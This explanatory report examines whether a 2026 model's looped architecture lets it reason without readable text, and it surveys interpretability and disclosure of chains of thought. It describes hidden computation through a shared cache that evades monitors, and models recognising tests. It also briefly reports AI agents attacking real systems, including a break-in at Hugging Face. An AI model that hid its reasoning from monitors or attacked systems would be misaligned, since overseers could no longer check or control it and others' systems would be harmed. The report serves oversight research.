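where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 22 layers, lists of 2,048 numbers and 32,768 tokens, the depth is 22 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,672. If the same model runs its layers twice, the depth doubles to 3,344, which is also the depth of an ordinary model with 44 layers of the same width. By this measure, looping is no worse than adding layers.

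The measure also helps judge Pachocki's reassurance. Redwood Research found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and depth in these models has grown slowly. It considers doubling depth through looping equivalent to years of ordinary growth. So "within a factor of two" rules out the designs safety researchers fear most, whose depth could be many times greater, but still allows a substantial change.

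A low depth doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this kind of argument. So far they agree that limiting depth guarantees little unless the limit is very low. The calculation also depends on treating tokens as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit is a matter of judgement.

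### How a low limit could mislead

The depth of a looped model is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes, but only if later passes can't feed their results back to earlier ones. Whether they can depends on the model's cache, where it stores numbers for every token it has processed so that its attention steps can reuse them.

In Nanbeige, each of the 44 steps has its own part of the cache. When the model processes a new token, each step can read only what that same step stored for earlier tokens. Results from late steps can get back to early steps only through the tokens the model writes.

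Suppose instead that both passes shared one cache, and that the second pass overwrote what the first had stored. At the start of the next token, block 1 would read results that had already been through all 22 blocks. The model could take those results through another 22 blocks and leave the outcome in the cache for the token after that. The longest unreadable path would then grow with the length of the text:

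| Tokens written | Longest path, separate caches | Longest path, shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 blocks | 44 blocks |
| 10 | 44 blocks | 242 blocks |
| 1,000 | 44 blocks | 22,022 blocks |

The model would still apply only 44 blocks to each token. It would still write 1,000 tokens, but they could all be dots because the calculation would move through the cache.

Geiping and colleagues tried a shared cache in their looped model and noted that it made the computation deeper than the number of loops. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing, but Raschka reports that it made the model worse while halving the size of the cache, so they released the version with separate caches. Even if a model's design allows this deeper computation, training may not teach the model to use it.

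In his published sentence, Pachocki doesn't specify whether he was measuring depth per token or over a whole answer, or explain how Astra's cache works. If he meant depth per token, his statement could be true even if Astra uses a shared cache. OpenAI could clarify both points in a sentence or two.

The number of loops could also change after training. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. Geiping and colleagues built a model with an adjustable number of loops. It has two opening blocks, four blocks that it can repeat, and two closing blocks. They varied the number of loops during training so that users could choose it later. The model applies 36 blocks to each token with eight loops and 260 blocks with 64 loops.

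That model stopped improving on a test of everyday common sense after about eight loops, but more loops kept improving its results in mathematics and programming. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that the largest open looped model so far, Loopie, uses only two loops. Large loop counts may therefore improve results too little to justify the extra computation, but nobody has published a test of this at Astra's scale.

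### Answers without written reasoning

Outsiders can test how much GPT-6 Astra works out before it writes anything, even though they can't count its layers. Subramani asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol questions that require several linked facts, and told them to give the answer immediately. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and collected 540 answers from each model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response.

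In one group of questions, the model had to identify the inventor after whom a city's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question harder by describing the city less and less directly:

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
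| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell from 70% to 62% as the chain grew longer. A fall is what one would expect if Astra was working through the links, but one this small could easily be chance. The gaps between the two models are too large to put down to chance, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. But both models failed every time to decode a short message in an unfamiliar cipher.

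Subramani describes this as an informal study. One person chose the questions, and the published table contains the examples Subramani found most instructive. A model may also have skipped some links. The answer to the airport question has to be an element whose atomic number is a plausible length for a surname, so a model could sometimes guess it. Guessing might explain some of Sol's successes with Belgrade, but not Astra's perfect score.

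*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a larger study by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors, provides a baseline. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without allowing written reasoning, and estimated each model's time horizon using the same kind of curve as METR. They measured how long people took on some questions and used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time for others. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019.

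*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the method to Astra with 37 of these benchmarks. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of them, and the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers deal with these near-perfect scores:

| Method | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no meaningful upper limit |
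| Astra, with 10 imaginary benchmarks added | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Astra, without the benchmarks it had almost completed | 9 minutes | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, original study | 3 minutes | 50 seconds to 62 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks contain tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and the researchers assumed that Astra would fail all of them. They find it implausible that a model could do days of human work without writing anything down, and Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, scoring 31% on Sudoku. But they chose the number of imaginary benchmarks by rule of thumb, and this choice alone lowers the estimate from hours to minutes. With only one imaginary benchmark, the median estimate exceeds an hour. The researchers' own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

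The original estimate for GPT-5.5 is also very uncertain. Its interval overlaps with Astra's, so the two horizons alone are weak evidence. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence because they don't depend on the curve. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 28% to 92% on the first version of ARC-AGI, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers gave Astra a different instruction that helped bring out this ability.

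The UK AI Security Institute made a similar estimate for Astra, about 30 minutes. OpenAI reports that the institute's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, also on competition mathematics, was only 3.6 minutes. The institute had limited time and warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's result.

These tests establish fairly well that Astra can answer much harder questions than its predecessors without writing out any steps, though the size of the improvement is much less certain. Astra's immediate answers also don't show everything it can do without written steps, because adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points.

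### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the decrease to shorter and less informative chains of thought. When Astra writes more, its monitorability mostly recovers, but it remains lower in a few tests.

Shorter text explains much of the decrease, but it doesn't explain why Astra writes less. It also can't explain the results of tests in which neither model wrote out its reasoning. Astra may write less because it can do more before each token, an ability that could come from looping or from better training.

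Raschka favours better training as the explanation. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to correct. The comparison would be better evidence if outsiders knew that neither model uses looping, but OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of either one.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls that OpenAI has to supervise, and this supervision may affect how they write the rest of their reasoning. They have become better at reasoning about and controlling their own reasoning. Improvements in pretraining have also made them much smarter even without written reasoning.

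The last reason may not be an alternative to looping. In the *SMELT* experiments, looping improved pretraining results for the same amount of computation. If OpenAI used looping for that purpose, "better pretraining" and "a new architecture" could both correctly describe the same change. Subramani similarly objects that "the model is more intelligent" doesn't explain how it fits more steps into a single pass.

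Subramani leans towards looping and suggests how it might work. Suppose a model stores facts about rivers in its tenth layer but identifies the river in the question only in its fifteenth. In an ordinary model, it is then too late to look the river up. A looped model runs through its layers again, so it can look the river up on the next pass. This fits a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, in which reusing layers hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems.

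The size of the jump also suggests that something unusual happened. If the horizon doubles every 373 days, as Ward and colleagues found, it should have grown from three minutes to about four in the roughly five months between GPT-5.5 and Astra. But looping, new training methods or better data could each have caused the jump.

A change in depth within Pachocki's limit might be enough to explain the jump. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding from open-weight models that the horizon doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, twice as many layers would multiply the horizon by

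$$2^{\,\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

and take it from three minutes to about 19, close to the estimate for Astra. The match proves little. Models with more layers are usually better in other ways too, and the post's author expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. Astra may also be less than twice as deep as GPT-5.5. But the calculation shows that Pachocki's figure doesn't rule out greater depth as the main cause.

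| Proposed cause | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers in the training data | Astra also did much better on Subramani's newly written questions, so this can't be the whole explanation | More new questions, especially in mathematics |
| Shorter chains of thought | They account for most of the fall in monitorability, but not for better answers without any written reasoning | An explanation of why they became shorter |
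| A stronger model | Stronger models often write less, but the jump is far above the earlier trend | Models of equal strength with and without loops |
| Looping | It fits the better results on linked facts, but so would extra ordinary layers | Disclosure of the architecture, and matched models |
| Other changes in training | Pachocki gives reasons of this kind | OpenAI's training records, and models trained without the changes |

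### What could separate the explanations?

Outsiders could make some progress with the closed models alone. They could ask Astra and Sol for hundreds of single facts, keep only those that both models answer correctly, and combine those facts into multi-step questions. If Astra did far better on these questions, its advantage would come from combining facts rather than recalling more of them, which would be consistent with Astra having greater depth. The result wouldn't distinguish 120 layers run twice from 240 different layers, and nobody has found a pattern of answers that would.

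Measuring a model's speed wouldn't show whether it runs 22 blocks twice or 44 different blocks once. Both take about the same amount of computation, so the two designs could respond equally fast. Outsiders also don't know what hardware OpenAI uses or how many customers share it.

Matched open models would be more informative. Researchers could train one model that runs 22 blocks once, another that runs 22 blocks twice, and a third with 44 different blocks. All three would get the same training text and reinforcement learning. Researchers would then test them without written reasoning, measure the length of their chains of thought, and check how well a monitor could predict their behaviour from chains of equal length.

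If the looped model did better than the single-pass model with 22 blocks, the extra pass would be responsible. If it matched the 44-block model in all the tests, depth would matter and looping would have no special effect. However, the 44-block model would have about twice as many parameters in its blocks, so it could store more facts. *SMELT* avoided this problem by adjusting other parts of its models. The models it trained had up to 54 billion parameters, so such experiments are possible well above toy size. Its main result concerns how well the models predict text, but researchers could run the other tests on models like these.

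An August 2026 experiment that Raschka describes shows why the later stages of training matter. Researchers fed a model's final internal state for each token into the computation for the next one, so that unreadable information could pass between tokens. In a base model with a billion parameters, this shortened the chains of thought on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The researchers didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the chains of thought too.

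Results from small models can also mislead. In a 2025 study of models that adjust the number of loops for each token, the ordinary design did better at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but the looped design matched and often beat it at larger sizes. Experiments on matched open models could show what looping tends to do, but applying the results to Astra would require some confidence that they hold at a much larger scale.

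It would also require knowing that Astra uses loops. OpenAI could disclose the number of layers and passes, whether the passes share a cache, and whether it can raise the number of passes after training. It could also publish results from any smaller versions it trained with and without loops. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly publish this kind of information and have outsiders verify it.

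## What can developers see that outsiders cannot, and what disclosure would help?

OpenAI could end much of the argument about Astra's architecture by publishing a few figures. They would not show how Astra solves a problem, which OpenAI may not know either, but the company has far more evidence than anyone else. Its engineers can record every number the model computes, change some of them and run the model again. They can also read text that customers never see. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that it monitors the full record of the model's work inside the company, including chains of thought, and all outside use in which Astra calls tools.

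Developers can record everything a model computes and still be unable to explain it. Anthropic's interpretability team has complete access to the company's models, yet its introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread* says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team has made the most progress on small problems, such as two-digit addition.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

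Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. It was an ordinary language model, not a reasoning model. The researchers could not simply list which of the network's basic units, its neurons, were active, because a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated tasks. They used a technique called circuit tracing instead:

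1. They trained a substitute for the model's feedforward steps. It computes roughly the same numbers using 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. They labelled features by looking at the text that activated them. One feature, for example, responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9.
3. They ran a prompt through the substitute, copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding a correction wherever the substitute's numbers were wrong.
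4. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the other features and the answer. They then dropped the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
5. They went back to the original model, strengthened or weakened some of the features, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, and its 6-and-9 feature leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

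The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method schools teach. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add through a separate process of adjusting its weights, and nothing in training forces the two to agree.

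This is good evidence that a model's account of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model computed the sum in a single forward pass and described its method only after answering. If a reasoning model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, later passes can use those words, so the written method may be the one it actually used.

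Outsiders could also test the two-path account on a closed model. If the approximate path went wrong while the last digit stayed right, the answer would be off by ten in either direction, for instance 85 or 105 instead of 95, whereas forgetting to carry would only give 85. Two-digit sums are probably too easy to produce many mistakes, so a tester would need longer numbers and a system with its tools switched off.

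### How good is the evidence?

A check is strongest when changing the original model produces a specific new answer. The 6-and-9 feature was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can find that volume's year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

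When another prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way, although the graph showed that this model used such a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

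One case comes close to what a doctor would want to know. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct problems the graph had shown as an alternative diagnosis. But in another case, about a tired man with swollen ankles, they could not tell whether the model had really compared two heart conditions before it suggested asking about chest pain. They warn that the technique is not advanced enough for anyone to trust medical answers without an expert.

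Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graph captures only a small part of what the model does. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model moved information from one word to another. In one example, the graph missed a crucial interaction because it ran through attention.

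The interventions also need careful interpretation. The researchers sometimes had to push features far beyond their normal strength, in one test to six times that level, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. Their procedure also holds some of the network's numbers fixed, which guarantees that certain internal effects match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, where the procedure does not guarantee a match.

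Scale is the biggest obstacle to using this method on a reasoning model, because a graph explains the choice of one token and a chain of thought can contain tens of thousands.

### From circuits to translation

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of explaining neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning in its chain of thought. The company also needs to explain incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model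 when it acted.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems whose solutions they can measure. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes their view that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and models that act in complicated environments.

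Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate internal states into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an internal state, which is a long list of numbers from one layer, and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the second copy learns to reconstruct them better. Accuracy is measured by

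$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where *h* is the true internal state, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average internal state, and 𝔼 means an average over many examples. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Take a state with only two numbers, (3, 4), and an average of (0, 0). If the second copy reconstructs (3, 2), the squared error is 4, compared with 25 for guessing the average, so the score is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

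A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. In principle the two copies could develop a private code, because the score doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to what the state represents. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised large departures from that style. The descriptions still contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

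The researchers therefore checked important findings in other ways. The 2025 study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the next line. The new tool gave the same result for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the second copy turn both versions into numbers and added the difference to the model's internal state. The next line then most often ended in "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

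The tool has also helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared in its answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Anthropic needed its training data to confirm that these examples were the cause.

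The descriptions are harder to check on whether Claude recognises a test, because nobody has an independent record of this. The researchers found signs of recognition more often in test transcripts than in real customer traffic, and less often after they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the tool works. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

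### How far can outsiders repeat this work?

Outsiders can repeat the methods on open-weight models, and developers have made this easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished translation tools for several popular open models, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* introduces a website where anyone can try them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The lens estimates how small changes in an internal state affect the model's later output, averaged over many pieces of text. The new version discards groups of examples that give noisy results. They published the code with a demonstration on an open Qwen model, but ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's early findings at a lab meeting.

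In *LatentQA*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, academic researchers train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal states. The training needs examples with answers the researchers already know, while Anthropic's translation tool needs only the internal states.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other means. This is a sensible first test, because if the method's graph missed a known mechanism, its graphs of unknown mechanisms would be poor evidence.

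Outside work can also challenge developers' assumptions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks have understandable jobs, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could study the original neurons and avoid the errors that a substitute introduces. His clearest evidence is an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons until ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI was interested enough to hold talks with Goodfire about a partnership or acquisition. An acquisition would move some of the best outside expertise inside a developer.

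None of this lets an outsider check what Anthropic found inside Claude. If another laboratory found the same two addition paths in Qwen, Anthropic's account of Claude would become more plausible, but if it found a different method, both accounts could be true. Some of Anthropic's checks also used information that doesn't come with a model's weights, including the training examples behind the Russian answers and the customer traffic it compared with tests. If an open-weight developer withholds its training data, outsiders can't trace its model's answers to training examples either.

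### Why companies hide the raw reasoning

When OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning in 2024, it gave a safety argument that Willison quoted. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This works only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. But a model without that training may write things that a company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI chose to skip the training and hide the reasoning from users.

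The argument is sound as a reason to hide chains of thought from the public. If millions of people could read every one, complaints about offensive or embarrassing passages would put pressure on OpenAI to train them away. The argument is much weaker as a reason to refuse access to a few researchers who know what to expect. It also depends on OpenAI keeping the reasoning free of such training, which outsiders can't check. Pachocki has acknowledged that OpenAI's supervision of messages and tool calls may affect the reasoning too.

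The commercial reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A competitor with enough chains of thought could copy some of a model's ability without paying for the original research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported evidence that the exact text matters. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how the company trained "student" models on programming and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from exact reasoning traces did better than students that learned from high-level summaries, after both had also received a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI is particularly worried about skills that attackers could use. Outsiders have sometimes extracted hidden reasoning, and OpenAI has strengthened its protections against this.

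The result supports the companies' claim that raw traces are valuable to competitors. It also implies that summaries leave out useful information, which matters to anyone who relies on a summary to judge an answer. It doesn't show that the traces are faithful, because the models in the maze experiments learned well even from swapped search records.

Secrecy also harms customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an automated process is doing, because the first sign that something is going wrong often appears in the chain of thought. Willison, who builds software with language models, called it a big step backwards to hide key details of how a model had handled his prompt.

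### Deng Yu's demand

Fields medalist Deng Yu argues that when a company announces a major mathematical result from its model, it should publish the model's chain of thought. Mathematicians who make a breakthrough give talks explaining their ideas, and Deng thinks companies that want credit for research should accept similar scrutiny. Companies usually refuse to share the chain of thought because they fear distillation, according to *AI治理丨当AI批量产出科研成果，大模型思维链共享前景几何？* (张 and 胡, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

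That fear is reasonable for all of a product's reasoning traces but less so for the trace behind one theorem. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it trained smaller models on its reasoning model's outputs, and a single trace, however long, would add little to a collection that size. A company could reply that a trace from an unreleased model might reveal a new technique to an expert, even if it were useless for training. In that case, the company could show the trace to a few mathematicians under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish their conclusions.

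Dong Bin, a mathematician at Peking University, thinks a company that claims a result should provide a proof that others can check and be as open as it can about how the research was done. He would leave the publication of weights and training data for a separate discussion. Wang Xiting, who studies interpretability at Renmin University of China, suggests that the company tell everyone the key steps and what the people and the model each contributed, and give independent researchers fuller records under agreed conditions. Both warn that the chain of thought may not reflect the model's actual computation.

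Full records would still let mathematicians check the abridged account of the unit distance proof against the original and see which ideas about the Riemann hypothesis came from Alpöge.

### What each disclosure would let outsiders test

Keeping fixed model versions available would be the easiest improvement, and it would remove the versioning problem that Michaelov and colleagues identified. Outsiders could then test claims about behaviour, such as Bubeck's statement about models since GPT-5.5, and other laboratories could repeat the tests a year later. A company would not have to reveal any secrets, but it would have to keep hardware available for old models.

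Developers could disclose a product fact called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps between points that a person can read. Redwood Research notes that a company can calculate it from the design before training begins. The organisation would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the maximum of 17,000 steps it found among open-weight reasoning models. A published figure of 20,000 for Astra would therefore rule out the designs that worry safety researchers most, while a figure in the millions would confirm their fears. Neither figure would show whether the model uses loops.

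Redwood Research considers the greatest depth a company uses in practice the most important number. It would also like to know the greatest depth the company could easily use, which would address Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI could increase the depth later. Under Redwood's definition, a company can't lower its figure by encoding the model's internal states as tokens, so text from a tool like Anthropic's translator would not count as readable if the model used it to pass along its own states.

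The measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high figure relative to its number of layers because the model performs long sequences of very small calculations. Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in the measure's definition. The figure also doesn't show how a model uses its depth, so Redwood Research wants companies to report monitorability as well, along with performance without written reasoning.

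If researchers had raw chains of thought, they could compare them with the summaries that customers see. They wouldn't need many. Suppose independent researchers chose 400 conversations at random and found that 40 summaries left out an important step. The true rate would probably be within three percentage points of 10%. That sample is much smaller than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so the risk of distillation would be small. The researchers would have to choose the sample themselves, because a company could otherwise pick its best summaries.

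If researchers could also edit a closed model's chain of thought and let the model continue from it, they could repeat the experiments that Zhao, Carlon and their colleagues ran on open models. They could find out which steps the answer depends on, but they still could not examine calculations that never appear in the text.

To study those, researchers need the internal states. A company could run the researchers' experiments on its own computers and return only the results, without handing over the weights. But internal states also reveal product facts. The length of each list of numbers and the number of places where one can be recorded reveal a lot about the architecture. A company that wants to keep its design secret can offer some of these experiments, but it would have to limit what the researchers see and publish.

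Outside auditors could see secret material and publish only their conclusions. For example, an auditor could confirm from the code that a published depth figure is correct. The value of such an audit depends on how much access the auditors get. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Henry reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and that their report doesn't mention any examination of its internal states. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query the model either. Investigators can re-examine an incident properly only if the developer has kept a working copy of the model.

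| Disclosure | What outsiders could test | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, dated versions | Behaviour claims, including whether an old result still holds | How the developer built the model, and how it gets its answers |
| Opaque serial depth | Whether a design allows much more unwritten computation than earlier ones | Whether the model uses loops, and what it does with the extra depth |
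| Raw chains of thought | Whether summaries are fair, and how well a reader can predict behaviour | Whether the text matches the computation |
| Chains of thought that researchers can edit | Which written steps affect the answer | Influences that bypass the text |
| Experiments on internal states | Mechanism claims | Whatever current tools can't explain, which is a great deal |
| Outside audits | Whether a developer's statements about its product are true | Details that the auditor has to keep confidential |

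### What the law requires

American state laws mostly concern how companies manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Neither law requires a developer to disclose a model's architecture or its reasoning traces.

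Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor might need to see traces or design documents, but the public has no right to them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the main design choices, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore probably find out whether Astra uses loops, but it would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets a summary of the training content instead. The Act doesn't require developers to publish raw chains of thought.

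Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Agreeing to hire an auditor doesn't by itself give the auditor a right to read reasoning traces, examine internal states or run the model.
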